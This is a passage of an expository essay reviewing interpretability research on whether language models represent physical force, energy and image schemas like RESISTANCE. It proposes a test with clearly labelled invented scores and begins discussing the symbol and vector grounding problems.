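S is the log-probability of the digits the model wrote for the third position, and ∂S/∂h_j is how fast S changes as coordinate h_j changes. If a coordinate has the value 2 and the rate is 0.3, its attribution is 0.6, so making the coordinate 1% larger would raise S by about 0.006. The researchers ranked the coordinates by their correlation with energy, divided them into groups of 1 to 64, and fitted a line relating each group's correlation to its attribution. For good forecasts, the slope was positive and largest in the middle layers, so coordinates more correlated with energy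 also tended to have higher attributions. For failed forecasts, the slope was near zero. The slopes for position and velocity were generally near zero in both cases.

Song and colleagues conclude that the energy-related activity contributes to the forecast. Their result is some evidence for the strongest of the three claims about representation, that a model uses the information. But an attribution describes only the effect of a tiny change to one coordinate, and a coordinate can matter for reasons unrelated to energy. The main version of the test also excludes the 10% of groups with the highest attribution in each layer, though the paper reports the slopes with those groups included too.

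They decided against steering because it was unclear how to build a direction for a continuous quantity. Liao and Cao's method for the pendulum network, which replaces the energy component of one state with that of another, might have avoided this problem.

### Luck and the size of the swing

In a search through 5,120 coordinates, some will correlate with energy by luck. Strong chance correlations are especially likely with total energy because it stays constant within each trajectory, so the 640 pairs contain only 20 different energies. If the coordinates also stayed constant within each trajectory and were unrelated to energy, then by a rough calculation the best of the 5,120 would still correlate with it at about 0.75, and the thirtieth best at about 0.6. Real coordinates change from step to step and partly duplicate one another, which lowers these figures. Even so, a correlation with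 total energy would have to be very high to be good evidence of more than luck.

The random values are a fair control only if each trajectory has one random value, just as it has one energy. With a new value at every step, the best coordinate would reach only about 0.15 by chance, which would make the real energies look better than they should. Song and colleagues specify only that the values were on the same scale as the energy. Shuffling the 20 real energies among the trajectories would be a safer control.

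Chance is a less likely explanation for the correlations with kinetic and potential energy, which change constantly as the masses move. Selecting the best coordinates should inflate the correlations for both good and failed forecasts, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. However, a model that outputs nearly the same number every time may no longer represent the motion at all, including its energy.

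The other doubt is whether these coordinates follow energy or just the size of the oscillation. For a single mass on a spring, the total energy is ½ × stiffness × (size of the oscillation)², so a coordinate that measured how widely the written numbers vary would correlate with energy. The comparison with the squared position doesn't rule this out, because neither the position nor its square measures the size of the oscillation around the resting point. In the published example prompt, the third position stays between 0.976 and 1.000, and over such a narrow range the squared position rises and falls almost exactly as the position does.

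The prompt doesn't contain enough information to calculate the energy. Doubling every mass and spring stiffness would double the energy but leave the positions the same at every step. Qwen can therefore at most represent some property of the motion that correlates with energy in these simulations. A better test would state the masses and stiffnesses in the prompt, then double them all without changing the positions. A coordinate should change if it represents energy, but not if it represents only the motion.

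The forecast doesn't require energy either. No outside force acts on the three masses, so their centre of mass moves at a constant speed. This fixes the third position once the other two are known:

x₃ = a + b × time + c × x₁ + d × x₂

The constants a, b, c and d differ between trajectories, but a model could in principle estimate them from the history. Qwen's errors suggest that it doesn't do exactly this. Still, as with the pendulum network, good forecasts alone are no reason to expect a representation of energy.

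### Orbits with and without Newton

An orbit gives a network more reason to represent force, because Newton's law of gravitation determines how a planet moves:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

F is the force between the planet and the sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Johannes Kepler had earlier predicted orbits by treating them as ellipses, without a law of force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested which approach a transformer's behaviour resembles. They trained one with 109 million parameters on ten million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions it hadn't seen. When it predicted one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that the planet stays still.

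Vafa and colleagues tested the transformer's inductive bias, the way it extrapolates from a small amount of new data, rather than looking for force in its activations. They created 100 small datasets in which the answer depended only on the true state of the system (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities), and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each. If the transformer had organised orbits by their physical state, the copies should have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. Instead, they often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

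The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to predict force itself. For the planets of our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the size of the force in thousands of other systems, then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples of systems produced five different laws. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method given the true state recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

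That comparison is somewhat unfair because the method that used the true state received the masses. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the transformer couldn't infer it from positions alone, although the force depends on it. But the missing masses can't explain the whole failure. In the test on our solar system, the researchers rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where the motion reveals more about both. Its implied law was F ∝ m₁ / eʳ, which weakens with distance but is still wrong.

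In a smaller test, three language models (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each received 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the results were poor, even though Newton's law must have appeared many times in all three models' training data. The prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and never mentioned force, so the models may have been able to calculate the force but failed to identify it as the quantity to predict. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

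Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit transformer's failure to its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own starting vector, so the model started with no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, a linear probe could read the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86, too imprecise to calculate distance reliably.

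Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on a simpler set of orbits with three changes. They supplied positions as continuous numbers, and they added noise to the positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many recent positions the model could use. This last change had opposite effects on how well linear probes could read force and the shape of the ellipse:

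| Positions available to the model | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The reason is that two positions are enough to predict the next one if the model can also work out the acceleration:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

With 100 positions, the model can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve. This model also made better predictions far ahead, even though it represented force less precisely. Liu and colleagues call the two models Newtonian and Keplerian, but an R² of 0.9 is still high, so the models differ in degree.

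Like the sensor on the valve, the two-position transformer carries something like a reading of force and has no language. It isn't clear that the transformer uses that reading, because Liu and colleagues relied on probes and didn't alter the force inside the model. They also didn't repeat the tests in which Vafa and colleagues adapted a model to new tasks. Their simulation leaves out the planet's mass, so "force" here amounts to acceleration.

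### Plausible and implausible videos

Multimodal models, which take images or video as well as text, can be tested on material closer to everyday physical experience. *Pixels to Principles* (Ballout, Jassim and Bruni, 2025) tested whether nine open models from three families, along with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, could judge if the events in short simulated videos were physically plausible. In an implausible video, a dropped ball might stop in mid-air or a rolling ball might pass through a wooden block. On GRASP, a dataset with 4,096 of these videos, no model averaged more than 54% correct. Guessing would give 50%, and people score about 80%.

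In the open models, a vision encoder turns the video into vectors, and a projection layer converts them into a form the language model can use. Ballout and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to classify videos as plausible or implausible from the activations at each stage. At the end of the vision encoder, the best probes reached 85.0% accuracy for the largest InternVL 2.5 model, 80.2% for a small LLaVA-OneVision model and 70.8% for a mid-sized Qwen 2.5 VL model. In all nine models, probes did worse on the final layer of the language model than at the end of the vision encoder, even when the prompt explained what would make each kind of event implausible. Accuracy usually fell after the projection layer too, but it rose in two InternVL models.

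Ballout and colleagues conclude that the language model makes poor use of what the vision encoder provides. The gap between the probes and the answers supports this, but the team probed only the last layer, where activations mainly serve to produce the next word. The information could be present in the middle layers and fade by the last one. The probes could also have learned a separate visual cue for each of the dataset's 16 scenes, such as a ball that ends up above the floor, because the training and test videos showed the same scenes. On IntPhys 2, a harder dataset with more realistic videos, probes on both parts of the models did no better than chance.

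Block towers involve something closer to BALANCE. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) used images of two to four stacked blocks with the top one off-centre. Before Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on the task, linear probes could predict from its activations whether the tower was stable and how far the top block was displaced, but the model's own answers were much less accurate. The researchers point out that a few pixels along the middle of the image are enough to determine stability, so the probes may be using a visual shortcut.

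The model was also trained to move the top block to the centre, either by trial and error in a simulator or from examples of correct moves. Both versions scored almost the maximum of 20 on this task. When the block was on the floor beside the tower, they scored −0.15 and −0.26 on the same kind of sideways move. Trial and error had no clear advantage over examples, though the model made only one move at a time and had no sense of touch.

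### Forces that cause no motion

None of these studies found force represented inside a language model. The transformers that Vafa and Liu tested weren't trained on language, and the only direct test of force in language models was based on their answers. Song and colleagues could have calculated the force on the third mass from the stretch of its spring, but they didn't include it among the quantities they studied.

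Energy can't substitute for force, because energy has no direction. A spring with a stiffness of 2 stores ½ × 2 × 3² = 9 units of energy whether it is stretched or compressed by 3 units. The force is 6 units in both cases, but it pulls inwards when the spring is stretched and pushes outwards when it is compressed. A model could therefore represent the energy perfectly without representing the direction of the force.

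Judging whether an event is physically plausible is even weaker evidence that a model represents force. A model can learn that unsupported balls fall without representing gravity. Similarly, if only the top block of a tower is off-centre, it falls when its centre passes the edge of the block below, so a model can judge the tower's stability from that one distance.

Forecasts of motion have a more basic limitation, because motion depends only on the net force. A crate at rest stays still whether two people push on opposite sides with 100 newtons each or 300 newtons each, so predicting its position doesn't require a network to represent either push. Yet people feel pressure or resistance when they push against something that doesn't move, and in force dynamics this is the case in which the stronger party holds the other in place.

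Text can describe a difference in force that positions don't show. Researchers could give a language model both descriptions of the crate and add that one person suddenly steps away. If friction is negligible, the crate should then accelerate three times as fast in the second case. If swapping an internal value of the model between the two descriptions changed its prediction accordingly, that would be evidence that the model represents the size of a force even while nothing moves.

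## Whether one internal feature serves literal and figurative uses

According to image schema theory, people understand figurative forces partly through bodily experience of physical ones. For example, experience with things like a crate that stays still when two people push equally hard on opposite sides helps them understand a minister keeping her job while rivals press her to resign. If language models have learned anything similar, the same internal feature might respond to both cases.

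### From conceptual metaphor to a prediction

According to conceptual metaphor theory, which Lakoff and Johnson introduced in the 1980s, people understand abstract things through the structure of more concrete ones. *Science Is Exploration* (Hicke and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2024) gives the example of LIFE IS A JOURNEY, the metaphor behind "she's at a crossroads" and "we have come a long way", although neither phrase mentions life or journeys. The concrete subject, journeys, is called the source domain, and the abstract one, life, is called the target domain.

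Leto and colleagues quote Lakoff's definition of such a metaphor as a mapping "in the mathematical sense", in which things in one domain correspond to things in the other. For example, the traveller corresponds to the person living the life, and a blocked road corresponds to a difficulty. Each domain rests on more abstract image schemas. The idea of a journey, for instance, presupposes motion.

Many of these metaphors are so ordinary that people rarely notice them. Hicke and Kristensen-McLachlan gave three GPT models a standard procedure for finding them, which counts a word as metaphorical if it has a more basic meaning elsewhere, often one that is more concrete or relates to bodily action. In a close check of 100 example sentences from Lakoff and Johnson's book, each model found every metaphor the book marks in more than 60 of the sentences, but all three had trouble with prepositions.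 None marked the "in" of "in the center of my field of vision", which Lakoff and Johnson treat as a container metaphor.

The theory is about people and makes no claim about language models, but it suggests a testable hypothesis. If a model has a counterpart of RESISTANCE, a direction that researchers learn from physical cases should also work for social and emotional ones. A model could write equally well about resistance under at least three other arrangements:

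- It could have a separate feature for each domain, having learned about stuck doors from one kind of text and stubborn committees from another without connecting them.
- It could connect the domains only through shared words such as "firm" or "resist". *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (2025) cites evidence that trigger words affect how well models identify the domains of a metaphor.
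- It could rely on a general feature, such as intensity or negative valence. Resistance often involves effort and frustration, so this feature would respond to it in every domain, but also to a loud party or a bad meal.

### Studies of metaphor in general

In the earlier invented example, three uses of "pressure" had the same value along a direction p and different values along a direction q. A counterpart of the PRESSURE schema in a model would resemble p, because literal and figurative uses would share it. Most studies of metaphor inside language models look for something like q, which separates the two kinds of use. A model could have both, so finding a direction like q doesn't show whether the model also has one like p.

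Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, searched for such a separating direction in seven open models from four families. After four labelled examples, each model labelled a sentence such as "The skin is dry" or "The wit is dry" as literal or metaphoric. The researchers patched activations from one sentence into the other to find which positions affected the label. Apart from the word that differed and the end of the prompt, the most influential activations were at the sentence's last word and the full stop after it.

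They then computed a difference of means at the full stop. In Llama 3.1 8B, a direction computed from sentences with metaphorical nouns, such as "The book is a puzzle", also worked on adjectives. Adding it moved the model's scores for literal sentences 67% of the way towards its scores for metaphorical ones, compared with 47% for a direction computed from adjectives. This transfer between parts of speech is good evidence that the direction doesn't depend on particular words, though the effects in the larger Llama model were much smaller.

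Li and colleagues also tested whether the distinction is the same in different sensory and physical domains. They used adjectives from eight domains, including strength, temperature and texture, with examples such as "warm coffee" and "warm welcome". Their method learns a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix R, and replaces the part of the activation that lies along them:

h′ = h − RRᵀh + RRᵀμ

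Here RRᵀh is the part being replaced and μ is the average activation for the opposite label. Training adjusts R so that this replacement flips the model's answer. They trained one set of directions on all eight domains together and another on each domain alone. Because the pooled set had more training data, they also trained a version with fewer examples. The table shows how often each set flipped the label on new examples in Gemma 2 9B:

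| Domain | Trained on that domain | Trained on all domains | All domains, fewer examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 78% | 92% | 85% |
| Texture | 51% | 77% | 59% |
| Depth | 23% | 92% | 86% |
| Temperature | 58% | 65% | 45% |
| Light | 52% | 58% | 41% |

When trained on fewer examples, the pooled set still did at least as well as the separate sets in six of the eight domains, all but temperature and light. Li and colleagues conclude that the pooled set captures a general concept of metaphor. But its training data included examples from the domain being tested, so the comparison doesn't show whether it would work in a domain it wasn't trained on. Even the reduced training data seems to have included 255 examples from each domain, or 2,040 in total, which would still be more than some of the separate sets had. Each set also contained 16 or 32 directions, enough for the pooled set to have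 a different direction for each domain.

The directions may also represent the answer "metaphoric", which the model was about to give, rather than anything about metaphor. Li and colleagues therefore applied them to a different task, in which the model explains what an adjective means. With "icy pavement", steering changed the explanation from "extremely cold and slippery" to "extremely cold and unfriendly". Across models and methods, steering at five times the strength used for labels produced a metaphorical explanation of a literal phrase 12% to 52% of the time. Steering in the other direction produced a literal explanation of a metaphorical phrase 3% to 28% of the time. The directions therefore affect more than the label, although not reliably.

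The study concerns metaphor in general, not any image schema. Its strength domain comes closest to force, but the method is designed to find what separates a strong rope from a strong argument, whereas a schema feature would have to capture what they have in common. Li and colleagues also dropped a set of metaphorical verbs because the models labelled them too poorly. This omission matters for research on force because English expresses force largely through verbs such as "push", "block" and "resist".

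*Contrastive Projection* (2026) reports what looks like the opposite result in Phi-2, a small open model. For each of the words "cold", "sharp", "bright" and "heavy", the study built a direction from three pairs of literal and metaphorical prompts and added it to a fourth metaphorical prompt. When the direction was added at double strength, the model's continuations returned to the literal domain for three of the four words. For "heavy", the word most closely connected with force, the model continued with "too dark", which describes mood rather than weight.

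The study then applied one word's direction to another word's prompt. The "sharp" direction made both a cold atmosphere and a heavy mood "sharp". If Phi-2 had a single axis from figurative to literal, the direction should instead have turned the cold atmosphere into low temperature and the heavy mood into weight. The study concludes that each source domain has its own mapping and that no general marker of figurative language exists.

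The two studies may be compatible, because the difference between literal and figurative uses of a word could be the sum of a component common to all words and a component specific to that word. Averaging over many words, as Li and colleagues did, would then mostly cancel the specific components and leave the common one. A direction built from "sharp" alone would retain everything about literal sharpness, which would explain why it makes the model write "sharp". *Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) also suggests such a mixture. It examined eight idioms, including "piece of cake", and found that some attention heads contribute to several of them. But the model seems to recognise each idiom by its own representation, with no direction for idioms in general.

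### Concreteness as a general explanation

The common component might reflect concreteness more than metaphor. In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, Ghosh and Jiang (2026) took Wikipedia sentences containing nouns that people had rated for concreteness and asked four open models how concrete each noun was in its sentence. They recorded activations at the end of the question and subtracted the average for abstract nouns from the average for concrete ones. They then combined the results from all layers into one direction per model.

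The researchers built this direction without labels for metaphor, but it separated figurative from literal nouns very well. They scored it by how often a literal use ranks above a figurative one, where 50% is chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, it scored between 93% and 96% on two sets of metaphors and two sets of idioms, while classifiers trained on the full activations for each set scored 95% to 99%. It scored lower, 60% and 86%, on metonymy, as in "the church joined the movement", where "church" means its members.

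Ghosh and Jiang also steered the models along the concreteness direction while the models rewrote sentences. Steering away from concreteness made 9 to 15 of 100 literal sentences figurative, compared with none without steering. Steering towards concreteness made 67 to 75 of 100 figurative sentences literal, compared with 39 to 52 without steering. Ghosh and Jiang acknowledge that the direction may include other properties correlated with concreteness. A noun can also lose concreteness without becoming a metaphor, as "root" does in "square root".

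One of their examples involves resistance. Llama rewrote "She struggled to push the heavy door open" as "The heavy door battled her attempts to push it open". The door became something like a human opponent, but she still pushes and the door still resists, so the pattern of force didn't change. We would expect this if a model represents the pattern separately from concreteness, but the evidence is weak because a model asked to rewrite a sentence tends to preserve its meaning anyway.

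The study tests a general property rather than a schema, but it reveals a serious problem for research on schemas. A probe trained to distinguish "pressure on the valve" from "pressure on the minister" could succeed just by detecting that the first phrase is more concrete. To isolate a pattern of force, researchers need to compare sentences that are about equally concrete, such as two about doors in which only one door resists.

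### Studies of particular schemas

Before this research began, people had already constructed vectors for image schemas. In *Representation Learning of Image Schema*, Yunus, Clavel and Pelachaud (2022) wanted a virtual character to make suitable gestures, such as raising a hand when talking about a high standard. They used an algorithm that looks up a word in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and follows links to more general meanings until it reaches one that a fixed rule assigns to a schema. They then represented each schema by a cluster of word vectors from BERT or SenseBERT, two earlier language models.

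The resulting distances between schemas depend on the rules as well as the models. The SenseBERT results are also partly circular, because its training had already used WordNet's categories. Yunus and colleagues were building a tool and didn't claim to have found schemas inside a model. Their work concerns particular schemas, but it can't show whether BERT would group words this way without the rules.

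Proietti, Alishahi and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Cognitive Linguistics*, instead searched for schemas in the model's own processing. They studied how Llama 3.2 1B chooses between "in" and "on", which cognitive linguists connect with the schemas CONTAINMENT and SURFACE. Their task puts the preposition at the end of the clause, as in "the drawer that the key is in". Both objects are therefore named before the model chooses, and researchers can trace which components affect the choice.

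This method suits circuit analysis because it turns a schema into a choice between two next words. The main risk is that a model could choose correctly by learning that "drawer" goes with "in" and "shelf" with "on", without representing an enclosure or a surface. The same approach could work for force, which also affects the choice of preposition. For example, a boat reaches the shore "despite" a current that opposes it and "thanks to" one that carries it there.

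### A proposed test for RESISTANCE

Nobody seems to have isolated a direction for force in a language model, so the test described here is a proposal, and all the scores are invented.

Researchers would write pairs of sentences that differ in whether something opposes a push, a request or a wish:

| Domain | With opposition | Without opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | She leaned on the bolted door. | She leaned on the unlatched door. |
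| Physical | The flood reached the concrete wall. | The flood reached the paper screen. |
| Social | The fraudster told his story to a sceptical clerk. | The fraudster told his story to a trusting clerk. |
| Social | The nurse suggested a safer rota to a stubborn manager. | The nurse suggested a safer rota to an agreeable manager. |
| Emotional | He wanted another drink and stayed in his chair. | He wanted another drink and ordered one. |
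| Emotional | She longed to apologise and said nothing. | She longed to apologise and did so. |

The physical sentences share no verbs with the social and emotional ones. Opposition is welcome when a wall stops a flood or a clerk doubts a fraudster, and unwelcome when a manager rejects a safer rota. Each domain should contain equal numbers of welcome and unwelcome cases, so that negative valence can't be mistaken for resistance. Negation should be balanced too, because "said nothing" is on one side of the table and "unlatched" on the other. The emotional sentences all use "and", since "but" would signal the opposition.

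For each sentence, researchers would record the activation h at the full stop, by which point the model has read everything. They would then learn a direction from physical pairs only:

r = average of (h with opposition − h without opposition)

A new pair counts as correct if the sentence with opposition has the larger value along r, so chance accuracy is 50%. With 200 pairs in each test, luck alone would usually give a score between 43% and 57%.

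Two further sets of pairs would help to separate the rival explanations. One reuses words from the physical training sentences in social ones. If "a rigid pipe" and "a flexible pipe" were in the training set, for example, this set could include "a rigid committee" and "a flexible committee". The other set has no opposition at all and varies only in intensity, as in "the crowd cheered wildly" and "the crowd cheered politely". In that set, the score is how often the more intense sentence has the larger value along r. Each column below shows what researchers might find if one explanation were entirely right:

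| Test (invented scores) | Shared pattern of resistance | Separate feature per domain | Shared words only | General intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New physical pairs, new words | 93% | 92% | 54% | 79% |
| Social pairs, words from training | 88% | 56% | 90% | 75% |
| Social pairs, new words | 85% | 52% | 51% | 74% |
| Emotional pairs, new words | 80% | 49% | 50% | 76% |
| Intense and mild pairs, no opposition | 54% | 53% | 50% | 88% |

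Success on social pairs with new words would be evidence against both separate features and a feature for shared words. It wouldn't rule out a feature for intensity, because intensity also transfers between domains. The last row therefore matters as much as the transfer scores. As a control, randomly swapping the two labels within the training pairs should bring every score close to chance.

Real results would probably be less clear. Suppose r scored 72% on social pairs and 68% on intensity. Researchers could learn a separate direction for intensity, remove it from r with the ablation formula, and repeat the test. If the social score stayed near 70%, intensity along that direction could not explain the transfer. They could do the same for valence.

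Researchers should also reverse the test by learning a direction from social pairs and trying it on physical ones. Conceptual metaphor theory holds that the physical domain structures the abstract one, but a language model is trained on physical and social uses together. If the direction transferred equally well both ways, that would show that the model has a shared representation, but would give no reason to think that the physical meaning came first.

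Researchers could test whether the model uses r by adding it at a neutral word and measuring the effect on a choice between continuations that don't name resistance. For example, "The bay had a current, and the boat reached the shore" can continue with "despite it" or "thanks to it". A social version might be "The board had a new chairman, and the plan passed". If the model uses r in both domains, adding it at "current" or "chairman" should make "despite" more likely relative to "thanks". Random directions of the same size should have little effect, and the intensity direction should have much less effect than r. If steering worked for the boat but not the plan, the model would seem to use r only for physical force, even if a probe could read it in both domains.

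### Whether a direction can hold a relation

Even a perfect score on these tests would not show that r represents which party resists and which one pushes, because r might represent only that a sentence involves opposition. Conceptual metaphor theory requires the parties to match as well as the overall pattern, so the minister has to correspond to the crate, and her rivals to the people pushing it.

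A simple sum of vectors can't show which thing acts on the other. Suppose a model represents the flood as (1, 0) and the wall as (0, 1), and adds them. The result is (1, 1) whether the flood pushes the wall or the wall pushes the flood. Adding a third vector for resistance changes both sums by the same amount, so they remain identical.

One solution is to give each role a vector too, and to multiply every number in an entity's vector by every number in its role's vector. This is called a tensor product representation. If the pusher is (1, 0) and the resister is (0, 1), the two situations become:

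| Situation | First entity with its role | Second entity with its role | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flood pushes, the wall resists | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| The wall pushes, the flood resists | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

A single direction can now show that the wall resists, because the fourth number is 1 only in that case. Another direction, which adds the third and fourth numbers, gives 1 in both rows, so it shows that something resists but not what. No single direction can identify every possible resister. To do that, a model needs either one direction for each entity or a further calculation that finds which entity fills the role.

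*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) argues that such products can explain the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find. The study compared SAE features with pairings of a word and its syntactic position, such as "actor" as the subject of a sentence. If models represent force in a similar way, an SAE might contain one feature for "wall as resister" and another for "minister as resister", but none for RESISTANCE. A researcher inspecting one feature at a time could then conclude that the model represents literal and figurative resistance separately, even though both features were built from the same role vector. Syntactic position is only a rough guide to force, since the wall is the subject in both "the wall held" and "the wall pushed".

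A transformer keeps a separate vector at each word, so it could also add the same "resister" direction to the vector for whichever thing resists, much like the role vectors that Qin and colleagues found at names in family trees. That direction could then represent resistance as a property of one party at a time. Researchers would have to look for it at a later mention of that party, because in "The wall held back the flood", the vector at "wall" is computed before the model processes the words that describe what the wall does.

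Marking each party as a pusher or a resister is enough for a single push but not for a chain of them. Suppose lobbyists press a minister. She resists them and presses her deputy, who gives in. The minister is marked as both a resister and a pusher, but those marks don't show whether she resists the lobbyists or the deputy. The model also needs a link between her and the lobbyists, which attention could supply when a later word makes it relevant. Aljaafari and colleagues found separate circuits for semantic roles, which suggests that models have mechanisms of this general kind, although nobody has tested them on force.

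The proposed test could therefore include a further stage that swaps the parties in each pair, as in "The flood pushed against the wall. The wall" and "The wall pushed against the flood. The wall". If r registers only that there is opposition, its value at the last word should be about the same in both. If it marks the resister, its value should be higher in the first. It should also be higher at "the minister" after a sentence in which lobbyists press her than after one in which she presses them. A direction that passed this stage but failed on chains of three would represent resisting as a property of one party, and the model would have to represent the relation itself somewhere else.

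## Whether representations learned from text are grounded

Grounding is whatever connects a representation to the thing or experience it is about. If a direction passed every test for RESISTANCE, including the ones that swap the two parties, researchers would know that the model keeps track of what resists, whether it is a wall or a minister. They still wouldn't know whether the direction is grounded in resistance in the world or is only about a pattern in the way people write. Experts are divided on whether text can provide grounding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a 2022 poll in which about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

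### Three senses of grounding

Part of the disagreement is about what "grounded" means. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) distinguishes three aspects of grounding. Sensorimotor grounding is contact with the world through the senses and movement. Causal or informational grounding is a reliable flow of information from the world to a representation. Social grounding is membership in a community whose members give reasons for what they say and are held accountable for it.

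Some cases have one kind of grounding without the others:

| Case | Sensorimotor | Causal or informational | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pressure gauge on a pipe | No | Yes | No |
| A person born unable to feel pain who uses the word "pain" | Not for pain | Yes, through other people | Yes |
| A language model trained only on text | No | Only through text | Disputed |

The person in the table has never felt pain, but she can say that her brother is in pain, and he can tell her she is wrong. A language model also learns about pain entirely from other people. Unlike the model, she has felt pressure, warmth and tiredness, which may help her imagine the pain they describe.

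*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) divides grounding more finely, into five kinds. Referential grounding connects a representation to a thing in the world. Relational grounding connects words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried". Communicative grounding is the work speakers do to make sure they understand each other, and epistemic grounding is a connection to a store of facts, such as a database. The paper treats sensorimotor grounding as a link between two representations in the same system, such as the word "football" and a stored pattern of kicking. On this definition, even a close link between "pressure" and signals from the skin does not explain what makes those signals about anything.

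Most of the arguments concern reference to external things such as apples or uranium. Embodied concepts raise a further question because a word like "pain" names an experience. The word "pain" in a model's output might refer to pain even if nothing in the model resembles being in pain.

### Arguments that text is not enough

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem for programs that manipulate symbols according to rules. As Coelho Mollo and Millière recount, he imagined a learner who knows no language and has only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. The learner can look up any string of characters but will find only more strings. If such a program can connect symbols only to other symbols, and those connections don't determine what any symbol is about, then the meaning has to come from the people who read the output.

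A language model works with vectors instead of symbols, and its vectors aren't arbitrary labels. The vectors for "red" and "orange" are close together because people use the words in similar ways. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the basic difficulty remains, since the model still relates numbers only to other numbers. They call this new version of the symbol grounding problem the vector grounding problem.

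Harnad thought neural networks could help ground symbols by linking them to sensory patterns, including the features that stay constant across a category of objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this connects one representation to another without explaining how either connects to the world. The objection applies to people as well, so a theory of grounding needs something more than sensory signals, though the signals may still matter.

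Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two castaways on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. The argument runs roughly as follows:

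1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate.
2. The octopus has access only to the expressions.
3. Nobody can recover the intentions from the expressions alone, without some other way to test guesses about them.
4. The octopus therefore can't learn what the messages mean, and nor can a model trained only on text.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail at a castaway's questions about objects it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. This counts against the prediction, but someone who accepts the first premise can still deny that the octopus would mean anything by a plausible answer.

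The third premise is more open to evidence. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, offered an empirical reply to Bender and Koller using BART and T5, two older language models. They fine-tuned the models on instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers. Each text stated what the beakers held at the start but not what they held later. The researchers then trained a probe to read each beaker's final contents from the activations at its initial description. (BART and T5 read the whole text at once, so activations at the start can reflect later sentences.)

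The probe described 75.0% of beakers correctly with BART and 75.5% with T5. A baseline that assumed nothing had changed scored 62.7%, and versions of the models with random, untrained weights reached 64.9%. The improvement is modest, and the probe got every beaker in a scene right only 7.6% of the time with BART and 14.3% with T5. On a second set of texts, from a game about exploring rooms, it correctly described 95.2% of objects and pairs of objects with BART and 96.9% with T5, compared with 81.8% for a baseline without a language model. Altering the representations also changed what the models wrote next in predictable ways.

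These results are good evidence that the models followed the situation a text described, including facts the text left unstated. But the beakers exist only in the text. An octopus that tracked the castaways' coconuts equally well would have an accurate record of what they had said about coconuts, and Bender and Koller's critics and defenders could still disagree about how to interpret that record.

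A third argument concerns what concepts contain. In the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's 1999 theory of perceptual symbol systems, concepts are partly re-enactments of perception. Floridi and colleagues illustrate this kind of view with the word "grasp". On this view, understanding the word involves the motor patterns for closing one's fingers and adjusting their pressure, as well as knowing that it goes with "hand". If those patterns are part of the concept and a text-only model has none, its concept of grasping is incomplete. This argument matters most for embodied concepts because it applies even if the model's word "grasp" refers to grasping.

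Coelho Mollo and Millière reply by imagining brain implants that record everything millions of people sense and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Its words for pushing would be closely linked to signals from eyes, skin and muscles. But the network, like a language model, would have learned from records of other people's contact with the world. If learning from records rules out grounding for the language model, it should do so for this network too.

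That seems right about reference, but it doesn't answer Barsalou, because the imagined network has the kind of representation that he says concepts contain and the language model doesn't. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings would carry far more information about the structure of the world than text does. Another reply, which Floridi and colleagues attribute to Dove, is that human concepts are only partly grounded in the senses, because language also lets people think about abstract ideas and distant events. A model could share the part that depends on language, though Dove accepts that in people this part rests on a bodily foundation.

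### Arguments that text can be enough

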